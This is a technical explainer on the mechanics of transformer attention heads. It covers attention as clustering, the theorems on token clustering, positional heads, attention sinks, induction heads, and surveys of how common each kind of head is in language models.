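Multiplying s by "jam" retrieves the box. Every entry of jam × jam is 1, so the result is Z + jam × hat × O. The second term acts as noise because it resembles none of the original words, so the closest match is Z. Dhayalkar views attention as a softer version of this retrieval, with a token's representation accumulating many such pairs as each layer adds its output.

The lexical mechanism fits this account well, because the key of a box label contains the word paired with it. The positional mechanism also fits if a position such as "second" can be a role. These findings support retrieval by role in general, but they don't show that models use the algebra of vector symbolic architectures.

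The model adds binding IDs to the names' representations instead of multiplying them. If it summed the two names and their indices into a single vector, the result would be the same whether the jam had index 1 and the hat index 0 or the other way round, as with the red apple and the green pear. But addition works in a transformer because "hat" and "jam" are separate tokens, each with its own representation.

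Dhayalkar's account also works best when the vectors for different roles are nearly perpendicular, so that they don't interfere. The vectors that mark the positions of nine pairs can't all be nearly perpendicular within the two or three directions that Lee and colleagues found, because among any nine vectors in three dimensions, at least two have a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value. Dhayalkar expects models to confuse variables when roles overlap, which agrees with the near misses in the middle of long lists, but any account with an imprecise index would predict the same errors.

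Dhayalkar reports no experiments but proposes several, such as testing how well a probe can recover a filler from its role as a representation holds more role-filler pairs. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) provide some earlier evidence in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. They found that the initial word vectors of GPT-2 small are nearly perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors that make up its attention matrices.

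Knittel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the input weights of individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 by adding a few of the model's own vectors. In the first layer, sums made mostly of word vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights of more than 80% of the neurons. In the middle layers, where they also used the output vectors of earlier layers, only 30% to 50% of the neurons reached 0.3. These results suggest that GPT-2 stores several features in one vector by adding them, as vector symbolic architectures do. The experiment doesn't test whether an attention head can use a role such as "jam" to retrieve a filler such as "Z".

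## What averaging within a group does to representations

Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to an average, and this average changes the representations. In the earlier example with a = (2, 0), b = (1.5, 0.5) and c = (0, 2), one step of attention moved a and b closer together and hardly moved c.

A transformer repeats this step across many layers. The table shows the distances between the vectors, assuming every layer uses the same maps and each token's output replaces its old vector.

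| Steps taken | Distance from a to b | Distance from a to c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.52 |
| 4 | under 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |

After two steps, a and b have almost merged and c is still far away, so the tokens form two clear groups. But c always gives a and b a little weight, which draws it toward them, and that weight rises as it gets closer. After five steps, all three vectors are nearly the same. The groups in this toy model are therefore temporary, and the vectors converge to a single value.

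### Attention as mean shift

The hypothesis that a head performs a step of mean-shift clustering rests on the same calculation. Mean shift moves each point x to the weighted average

m(x) = Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ),

where k is larger for closer points, and repeats this until the points stop moving. If k is the exponential of the attention score, m(x) is exactly the output of a head whose value map is the identity.

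A common choice for k is the Gaussian function exp(−|x − y|²/2), which depends only on distance. The exponential of an inner product is closely related to it:

exp(x · y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2) · exp(|x|²/2) · exp(|y|²/2).

The factor that depends only on x is the same for every candidate y, so the softmax cancels it. If all tokens have the same length, the factor for y cancels too, and attention with identity maps is exactly mean shift with Gaussian weights. If the lengths differ, longer vectors get more weight than their distance alone would give them. In a trained head, the query and key maps also change which tokens count as close. Liu and colleagues suggest that different heads cluster tokens in different projections.

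Their argument sets the value map to the identity, and there is no reason to expect trained heads to do the same. It also includes the skip connection, which adds the output to the old vector, so each step is much smaller than in the example. In OPT-175B, a large language model, Liu and colleagues found that a token's representations in consecutive layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 from the second layer on. Any clustering would therefore have to build up gradually over many layers.

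### What a group gains and loses

Suppose a head groups the earlier vectors "cat" = (1, 0, 1) and "dog" = (1, 0, −1), whose coordinates stand for animal, colour and which animal it is. If each word attends equally to both, both receive the average, (1, 0, 0), which contains only the shared concept. A probe or a later layer could easily recognise an animal from this average, but if it replaced the old vectors, nothing could recover which animal it was.

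With a skip connection, "cat" becomes (2, 0, 1) and "dog" becomes (2, 0, −1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, although the difference between them stays the same. In general, if a member of a group is μ + d, where μ is the group's centre and d is what sets the member apart, adding the centre gives 2μ + d. The concept becomes stronger, and individual differences become relatively weaker but do not disappear.

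A head that avoids attending to the token itself, like the one in GPT-2, could erase more information. If "cat" received only "dog"'s vector, it would become (2, 0, 0) and lose its identity even with the skip connection. The loss would be smaller in a larger group, because the other members' differences would partly cancel in the average.

### When a head passes on something else

All of this assumes that tokens pass on the same features the head used to match them. In the next table, only the combined value and output map changes, while the attention weights and the skip connection stay fixed.

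| What the value map does | "cat" afterwards | "dog" afterwards | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on everything | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | 0.6 |
| Passes on everything with the sign reversed | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Passes on only which animal it is | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| Writes the animal coordinate into the colour coordinate | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | 0.33 |

A plot of the attention weights would look the same in all four cases, with animals attending to animals, but only the first head strengthens the concept. The second removes it and leaves only the differences. The third changes nothing, because the differences between "cat" and "dog" cancel out. The fourth gives both words a feature unrelated to why they attended to each other.

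Heads in language models sometimes match tokens on one property and copy a different one. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in which the last token of a word collects information from the word's earlier tokens. The head finds these tokens by a feature that marks them as part of the same word, and copies their more specific content.

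They also measured how the value map and the averaging each affect token similarity in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. They first let each token receive only its own value, which isolates the value map. On average, this made the tokens of a text less similar. Mixing the values with each head's real attention weights then raised similarity by slightly more than the value map had lowered it. When they gave every visible token equal weight instead, similarity rose much further. They enlarged each head's output to match the size of the representation it was added to, so the measurements show the direction of the effect better than the size of any one head's contribution.

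The effect of averaging on the difference between two tokens depends on the value map. Let M be the combined value and output map, and let d be the difference between the tokens. If each token attends only to itself, the difference becomes d + Md. When Md points roughly the same way as d, the tokens move apart, and averaging removes this extra separation. When Md points against d, the tokens' own values already pull them together, and averaging can weaken that pull.

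Súkeník and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about how representations vary, that more even attention makes tokens more similar if d · Md is positive on average. About half of the heads they measured meet this condition. Few meet the stricter condition under which more even attention makes tokens less similar. The mean-shift reading therefore correctly describes the usual direction of the effect in these models, even though their value maps are not the identity.

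### Clusters in idealised transformers

What happens after many layers is a question about repeated averaging, which mathematicians study by treating tokens as moving particles and depth as time. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, let each token change at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ weight(i, j) V xⱼ,

where V is the value map. All the maps stay the same at every depth. With V equal to the identity, the vectors grow exponentially, so the researchers divide out this growth by setting zᵢ = e⁻ᵗxᵢ. The equation then becomes

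dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ weight(i, j)(zⱼ − zᵢ),

which means that each token moves toward the weighted average of all the tokens.

If W, the query-key matrix, defines a true inner product, then from almost all starting positions the rescaled tokens provably converge to the corners of a convex shape. The shape has far fewer corners than there are tokens, so many tokens end up at the same point. These points are not necessarily the centres of groups that were close together at the start. In one dimension, the tokens at the two ends attract nearly all the attention, because inner products grow with vector length. A token joins the extreme token on its side, which may be far from its nearest neighbours.

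The result is different if V has a single largest eigenvalue and that eigenvalue is positive. Under a further condition on the query and key maps, the tokens then converge to at most three parallel planes (or their equivalent in higher dimensions). Tokens on the same plane agree in one coordinate and can differ in all the others. This is more like sharing a concept than merging completely, because "cat" and "dog" could agree on being animals and still be different animals. However, the eigenvector for V's largest eigenvalue determines which coordinate they agree on, and the theorem doesn't connect that coordinate to a category.

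### Decoders and the first token

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so no other token influences it. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved that if all representations are normalised to length 1 and V is the identity, all tokens converge to the first token's representation for almost all starting representations. This holds for any query and key maps, so the long-run result is the same whether the head attends to similar tokens, opposite ones or according to some other rule.

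Reaching this long-run state may take far more layers than any real network has, though. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle, with all maps equal to the identity and large scores, the tokens formed seven clusters by time 150. The clusters hardly moved until at least time 500, and then began to merge. The toy example with a, b and c went through the same stages much faster. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) describes a similar sequence for encoders, in which tokens quickly collapse onto a few dimensions, then form clusters that slowly merge one after another.

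The long-lived clusters in the decoder simulation tend to form around particular tokens. Karagodin and colleagues find these tokens by going through the sequence in order and selecting each one that is more than a certain distance from all those already selected. In the simulations, the selected tokens attracted most of the others. The distance shrinks as scores grow, so sharper attention produces more and smaller groups. Each group gathers around an early member rather than at the average of its members, so word order affects what they have in common. The researchers proved that some of the selected tokens stay nearly still for a long time, but could not prove that the clusters form around them.

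For other value maps they made two conjectures. If V has distinct positive eigenvalues, all tokens should end up in at most two clusters, at the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and at the point opposite it. If several directions share the largest eigenvalue, all tokens should end up in one cluster. In both cases, the query and key maps would not affect where the clusters end up.

### How attention can hold tokens apart

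*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproved the two-cluster conjecture with an example of two tokens on a circle. The value map is V = diag(8, 3), so its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), and the query-key matrix is W = diag(0, (25/9) ln 2) ≈ diag(0, 1.925). The tokens are at x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). According to the conjecture, the second token should move to (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

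Its score with the first token is 0, because W ignores the first coordinate. Its score with itself is 1.925 × 0.6² = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The exponentials are 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The values are Vx₁ = (8, 0) and Vx₂ = (−6.4, 1.8), and the output is

⅓(8, 0) + ⅔(−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2) = 2x₂.

The output points in exactly the same direction as the token, so the token stays where it is.

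The position is also stable. If the second token moves toward (−1, 0), to (−0.9, 0.44), its second coordinate shrinks and its weight on itself falls to 0.59, which gives the first token more influence. The output, (−0.97, 0.77), then turns the second token back. If the second token moves the other way, to (−0.7, 0.71), its weight on itself rises to 0.73. Its own value, which V stretches mainly along the first coordinate, then pushes it back toward (−1, 0). In 20,000 simulations from random starting positions, 38% ended with the second token away from both of the predicted points.

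The second token permanently gives a third of its attention to a token pointing almost the opposite way (their cosine is −0.8), yet the two never become more alike. Yi gives other versions of the example in which the query and key maps are identical and W defines a true inner product, so even a head that measures similarity can keep tokens apart. In another example, three tokens settle in directions at least 90 degrees from each other.

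The two-cluster conjecture holds if W meets certain conditions. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) assume that W scores the leading direction of V separately from the other directions and does not weight the others much more heavily than the leading one. They prove that once all earlier tokens have settled at the two predicted points, the next token keeps returning to one of them, except along a single path. Yi found counterexamples as soon as the weight on the other directions exceeds its limit.

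The one-cluster conjecture has been partly proved. Yi proved that when several directions share the largest eigenvalue, every final state other than a single cluster is unstable, because a token that would otherwise be stuck can escape along one of the extra directions. It has also been proved that almost all starting positions lead to one cluster when there are no more tokens than directions sharing the largest eigenvalue, or when all directions but one share it. The general case is still open.

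### What the idealised models leave out

These theorems mostly describe a single head, without MLPs, that applies the same maps infinitely many times. In a real network, every layer has its own maps, and the outputs of several heads add up and may cancel. Each head's value map also covers only a small part of the representation, at most 64 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, while an identity value map covers all of it.

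Some results relax one of these assumptions at a time. Nguyen and colleagues let the maps change with depth as long as they eventually settle, but acknowledge that their conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models. They also simulated a network with four heads, 5,000 identical layers and two-dimensional representations, in which 64 tokens gathered at two opposite points.

In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied very deep networks with random weights, as they are before training. They proved that the randomness keeps the tokens from all gathering in one cluster, and that two tokens may instead settle at opposite points. Accuracy fell in their experiments when they suppressed the randomness.

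Training the MLPs can let tokens separate again after attention has clustered them. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, kept the attention fixed and trained only the MLPs, with a penalty on large weights. Tokens clustered in the first layers, stayed clustered through the middle ones, and could separate near the end. The penalty discourages the MLPs from working against attention in every layer, and only the tokens' final positions affect the loss. Training therefore favors letting attention cluster the tokens and separating them in the last layers.

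### Do tokens become more alike in trained models?

In measurements of trained models, token representations converge somewhat but do not steadily collapse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found that in GPT-2 Medium and vision transformers, many tokens reach a cosine similarity of 1 with one another while others remain distinct. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, the tokens of a text become more aligned and occupy fewer directions, most clearly in the late layers. This conflicts with the model of Isobe and colleagues, in which tokens separate late.

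Earlier layers can spread tokens out instead of drawing them together. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used the distances from each token to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the tokens of a text occupy locally. They tested 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The number of dimensions peaked in the early to middle layers, so the tokens spread out before they contracted. Models that apply the same averaging at every depth do not predict this rise.

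Shuffling the words raised the peak in the estimated number of dimensions. A coherent text thus occupies fewer dimensions than the same words in random order, as one might expect if related words come to share information. But the estimate doesn't count clusters, and a text could occupy few dimensions without forming any.

A rise in average cosine similarity is also weak evidence of clustering, because adding the same vector to every token can raise it without changing the distances between tokens. For example, if "cat", "dog" and "red" each gain a fourth coordinate with the value 5, the cosine similarity of "cat" and "dog" rises from 0 to 0.93, and that of "cat" and "red" from 0 to 0.94, but no group has formed.

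Something similar may happen in Llama models. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that tokens become more similar to the first token in deeper layers, but their similarity to the token at position 50 shows no consistent trend. If tokens were gathering into one cluster, their similarity to an ordinary token should rise too. The rising similarity to the first token may only mean that other tokens point less directly away from it. Súkeník and colleagues found that the cosine between the start marker and every other token was negative in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B.

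### Do the clusters match concepts?

Few of these measurements use labeled tokens, so most can't show whether similar tokens share a concept. The best evidence comes from image models, and it is mixed. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that token directions settle in the later layers and that the average paths for different image classes end in separate regions. Each token's cosine with its own final direction also approaches 1, but it must reach 1 at the last layer in any network.

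In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) found no such order in individual tokens. They trained a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they plotted the final representations along the two directions of greatest variation, tokens from different classes overlapped with no clear structure. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between an image's tokens stayed low in every layer. Averages can separate even when individual tokens overlap, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

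Zhang and Papyan then replaced the ordinary heads, which pass on an average of other tokens' values, with "Laplacian" heads, which pass on the token's own value minus that average. The network can learn to reverse the sign of this difference, which lets it directly shrink a token's distance from its group. In the "cat" and "dog" example, the skip connection left that distance unchanged.

With Laplacian heads, tokens became more similar in deeper layers and formed separate clusters for each image class. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.0% on CIFAR-100 when all twelve heads in each layer were Laplacian, and from 81.5% to 82.7% on ImageNet when three were. Losing differences between tokens can therefore help if the task doesn't need them. In image classification, all patches in an image share one label, so a network can discard whatever distinguishes a bear's ear from the snow beside it. The same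 loss would hurt a model that had to separate two cars, and the late layers of DINOv2 already tend to merge them.

All patches of an image share its class, so these clusters don't show whether attention groups the patches of one kind of object within a scene. For example, the patches of a postbox in a photograph labelled "car" would also belong to the car cluster.

In language models, Zhang and Papyan instead grouped tokens by the token that follows them. Laplacian heads made these groups easier to separate and slightly improved next-token prediction. For example, "cat" and "dog" would be in the same group in "the cat sat" and "the dog sat", but in different groups in "the cat purred" and "the dog barked", even though both are animals.

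## Heads that attend for other reasons

Suppose a language model processes "cat dog horse cat", and one of its heads attends from the last word to "dog". The head might be grouping animals, always attending two tokens back, or finding the earlier "cat" and attending to the word after it. All three rules fit the attention weights for this one text, but small changes to the text can show which rule the head follows. The table shows where the last "cat" would attend under each rule.

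| Text | Two tokens back | Word after the earlier copy | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat dog horse cat | dog | dog | dog and horse |
| cow dog horse cat | dog | no copy to find | cow, dog and horse |
| cat dog red horse cat | red | dog | dog and horse |
| cat blue horse cat | blue | blue | horse |

Many heads in language models follow rules like the first two, neither of which requires the words to have anything in common. When no token fits a head's rule, the head usually attends to the first token of the text.

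### A fixed distance back

Most current language models add position through rotary encoding. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If pair l turns by θₗ per token, the score of a token at position i attending to position j is

score(i, j) = Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ).

Aₗ is the length of the query's part in pair l times the length of the key's part, and φₗ is the angle between the two parts before the rotation. The tokens' content affects the score only through Aₗ and φₗ. If all tokens have nearly the same query and nearly the same key, Aₗ and φₗ are nearly constant, and the score depends almost entirely on the distance i − j.

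A head can attend one token back by setting φₗ = −θₗ, so that every cosine reaches 1 at a distance of 1. If two pairs turn by 1 and 0.3 radians per token, and both A values equal 1, the previous token scores 2 and the tokens on either side of it score 1.50. With the faster pair alone, the token seven places back would score 0.96, almost as much as the previous token's 1. With both pairs, it scores only 0.73, compared with the previous token's 2. But the two pairs almost line up again at a distance of 20, where the score is 1.82, so a head needs more pairs for longer texts. The open model Mistral-7B has 64 per head. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the fastest completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million.

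In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to one fixed distance below five tokens. When they replaced the texts with 6,000 random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their attention at the same distance, and many gave that distance more attention than before.

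In these heads, the queries or the keys are almost the same for every token. On average, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the squared size of the queries or of the keys. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, this happens because all word vectors share a large common component, which the query and key maps pick out. In Qwen, large biases have the same effect. So before the rotation, a query is about equally similar to every key, and similarity can't determine which token the head attends to.

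*Round and Round We Go!* (2024) found that the positional heads of Gemma 7B rely mostly on the fastest rotations. It also proved that a head with no position encoding can't learn to attend only to the current token or only to the previous one.

But some heads that attend to the previous token depend on content. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues studied heads that attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" in "Aunt Sally". Most of the attention score came from pairing a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key, which also responds to words like "Mr." The two features complement each other without being alike. Kamath and colleagues did not measure how much position contributed to the score.

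### Attention sinks

In many heads, most tokens attend mainly to the first token of the text, which is usually a start marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

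The usual explanation is that the softmax means a head must attend to something, but it can leave the representation almost unchanged by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head does little except after an apostrophe. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the same combination of high attention and small value vectors for separator tokens, which mark boundaries in a text.

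*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proved that some tasks force a softmax model to form a sink. In these tasks, the model must give a fixed default output on most inputs and compute something only when a trigger appears. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks formed.

The first token suits this role in a decoder because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that no other token can change the first token's representation through attention, which makes it a stable reference point.

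Barbero and colleagues think sinks also help keep tokens distinct. Repeated averaging tends to make tokens alike, and a head that attends to a sink does very little averaging. They predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would form more sinks. The Llama counts fit the prediction about size. To test the one about length, they trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at greater lengths.

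They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". Without the start marker, the change affected the other tokens' representations much more. This is weaker evidence, because removing the marker may break the model. In their own training runs, removing the marker from a model always trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

A head with an attention sink can still be active. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers that look the same on an attention map. The first has a tiny value vector and adds almost nothing. The second has a value vector of normal size and gives nearly the same information to every patch. DINOv2-Giant has both, the first mostly in early and middle layers and the second in deeper ones. Setting a sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the final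 representations if the sink was of the first kind, but did change them if it was of the second.

The second kind gives the same thing to every token, whether it represents a car or a postbox, so it doesn't form groups.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". This takes two heads in different layers:

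1. A previous-token head attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" and adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the representation of "Sally".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches this information in the key of "Sally".
3. The induction head attends to "Sally" and copies it, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

Induction doesn't depend on what the words mean, as *What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out. The paper tests for induction heads with sequences of 128 random tokens, each sequence appearing twice in a row. It measures how much each token in the repeat attends to the token that followed its first occurrence, and counts a head as an induction head if the average is above 0.3. Random tokens have no shared topic, so a head can't pass this test by grouping words by category.

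In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second type of induction head, which copies whole words. Many words consist of several tokens. Llama 2, for example, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the second "waxwing" in a text and inserted it into another text that lacked the first "waxwing". If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably copied more than the next token. They call heads that copy whole words concept induction heads, and the ordinary ones token induction heads.

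When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept induction heads instead attend to "ane", the last token of the word, because models tend to store a word's meaning there.

To see what each type does, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B lists of ten items to repeat or transform. They then disabled the strongest heads of one type by replacing their outputs with averages.

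| Task | Token induction heads disabled | Concept induction heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Repeat English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy falls |

Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B but less clear for Pythia 6.9B. With 32 token induction heads disabled in each model, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied exactly, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

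Concept induction heads carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". This experiment tested the heads' outputs. When the researchers measured where the heads attend, the attending token was random, so its meaning can't explain why it attended to the end of a particular word.

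Other induction heads match tokens that are related but not identical. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The query contains the "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains "line break after an 'ee' sound". Similar heads match opposites, kinship terms, words across languages, or the first items of two lists. The likeness between "gleam" and "dream" guides the attention, but the head attends to what came after "dream" rather than to "dream" itself.

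### Does the shared trace make it grouping?

When the induction head acts, "Sally" already carries a trace of "Aunt", so the query and the key share a feature. This makes induction a clear case of matching on a latent value, but it doesn't support the grouping claim, because the two tokens don't become alike in the way that grouping requires.

To see why, suppose each representation has one part for the current word and another for the previous word. Two parts have an inner product of 1 if they contain the same word and 0 otherwise. An ordinary comparison matches current word with current word and previous word with previous word. The induction head instead compares the current word in the query with the previous word in the key. In "visiting Aunt Sally … sad, Aunt", the second "Aunt" then has these values:

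| Earlier token | Current word | Previous word | Similarity to the second "Aunt" | Score from the second "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Aunt" | Aunt | visiting | 1 | 0 |
| "Sally" | Sally | Aunt | 0 | 1 |

An induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current word rather than to the copy itself, even if that token has zero similarity to the current word. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that induction needs two layers because the current word and the token the head attends to initially share no information. The first layer has to copy information about the earlier word into the token that follows it.

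The trace doesn't define a new group either, because tokens with the same trace don't attend to each other. Suppose the text also mentions "Aunt Mary". "Mary" and "Sally" now both carry the trace "Aunt", so a head that grouped tokens by trace would link them. But the induction head compares the current word "Mary" with the trace in "Sally", which is "Aunt", so the score is 0.

The difference also shows in how well the words themselves predict a head's attention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared the behaviour of each head in GPT-2 small with a prediction based on which words occur and how often they occur together. The prediction worked almost perfectly for duplicate-token heads, which attend to the same word, but poorly for induction heads. A head that grouped words by a fixed category should be predictable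 in the same way as duplicate-token heads.

### Reading a score feature by feature

Real heads can combine several of these reasons in a single score. To separate them, Kamath and colleagues write each representation as a sum of features, plus a bias and a remainder. If token x contains feature fₘ with strength aₘ and token y contains feature fₙ with strength bₙ, the features contribute

Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ fₘᵀWfₙ

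to the score, where W is the query-key matrix. The researchers can then list the pairs of features that raise or lower the score most. They call these contributions query-key attributions.

In the earlier "Aunt Mary Sue" example, one strong pair was "Mary" in the query and "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and another was the aunt-or-uncle feature in both. These are separate reasons for the same attention, because "Mary" in the query contributes little when paired with the aunt-or-uncle feature in the key.

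The aunt-or-uncle feature matters for the prediction too. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature in the keys of the relevant heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". Induction in a large model therefore combines matching on the previous word with a preference for a category.

Other pairs of features are dissimilar or lower the attention score. The heads that check whether a banana is yellow also check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where the token "23" has a feature for numbers that differ by 5. In some of these heads, this feature raises the score with "5" and lowers it with "6". The others make the same comparison with the opposite effect, so they attend more when the sum is wrong.

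Franco and colleagues split attention scores into the singular components of W, which avoids having to identify features first. They studied heads that help GPT-2 and Pythia-160M predict whose name should come next in a sentence. In Pythia, one to four components usually accounted for a token's advantage over competing tokens. Randomly rotating the components removed this pattern, so the sizes of the singular values alone don't explain it.

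The components that mattered were often among the weakest in W. A summary that gives the strongest components the most weight, such as Pan and colleagues' average cosine, could therefore indicate that a head compares like with like even if weaker components determine where it attends in a particular text.

### One head with several jobs

Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three different things:

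- It joins the parts of a split year. The model divides 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It joins the parts of a split word, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model measure the length of a line.

When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their directions of greatest variation, the three jobs formed separate clusters. The first two jobs link different parts of one thing, which resembles binding, and only the third links tokens of the same kind. A researcher could therefore use the same head as evidence for either binding or grouping by similarity, depending on the text.

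Even a head that seems to do a simple job can have hidden limits. This head attends strongly from the second part of a year to the first for the years 1000 to 1986, but not for 1987 to 1999. Neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had suggested this limit, and the researchers found it only by trying one year after another.

Another head seemed to be specialized for selecting the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it also selects other content the model has marked as relevant, such as information about a speaker in a dialogue. The features for these kinds of content are nearly perpendicular in the token representations, but the key map turns them into similar keys. The researchers think the head may be doing one general task in all these cases, though they examined only a few examples.

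### How common is each kind?

Oskin surveyed all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which include line breaks and the first 64 tokens of each passage. The next table shows where the rest went.

| Destination | Share of attention outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The token itself or one of the previous 64 | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
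| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| Induction: the token after an earlier match | 3.4% |
| An earlier copy of the token, or the token before that copy | 2.5% |

The census has no row for attention between words of the same category, and no other census seems to measure it. The rows also record where attention goes without giving the reason. A word may attend to the previous word because of that word's position, because the two form a phrase, or because both refer to animals.

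In the table, attention to distant content words makes up only about 7% of all attention, including attention to sinks, so grouping with those words can account for at most that share. There is no similar limit for nearby words, which often share a topic.

Counting heads instead of attention doesn't solve the problem, because most heads don't belong to a single type. In the median head, the largest category received only 23% of the attention outside sinks. Distant content words were the largest category for 490 heads, and the previous token was the largest for 214.

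Smaller counts of attention heads also leave out grouping by similarity. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scored 192 heads for attention to the previous token, nearby tokens, the start marker and induction targets, and found five induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found far more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small.

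In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features, including some for surnames and for words about directions, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. But they struggled to reproduce the original patterns accurately, so their method may find induction more easily than other kinds of attention.

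Oskin's study offers some evidence on whether distant attention follows words or categories. Sixteen heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word were especially useful for predicting the next word. They often attended to a copy from the same scene rather than a more recent one, so they respond to more than the word itself. In one novel, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach" by using an earlier "to tell the coach".

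However, attention to a category seems to fail over long distances. Oskin hid an item in a long text along with three similar ones and asked about it. Questions that used the item's own word succeeded about nine times in ten, even when the item was 32,000 tokens back in Mistral-7B or 128,000 back in Llama 3.1 70B. Questions that only described the item worked at least as well at 1,000 tokens, but succeeded at most 16% of the time at those distances. In Oskin's illustration, a model asked about "the pet" doesn't find a distant passage about "the cat".
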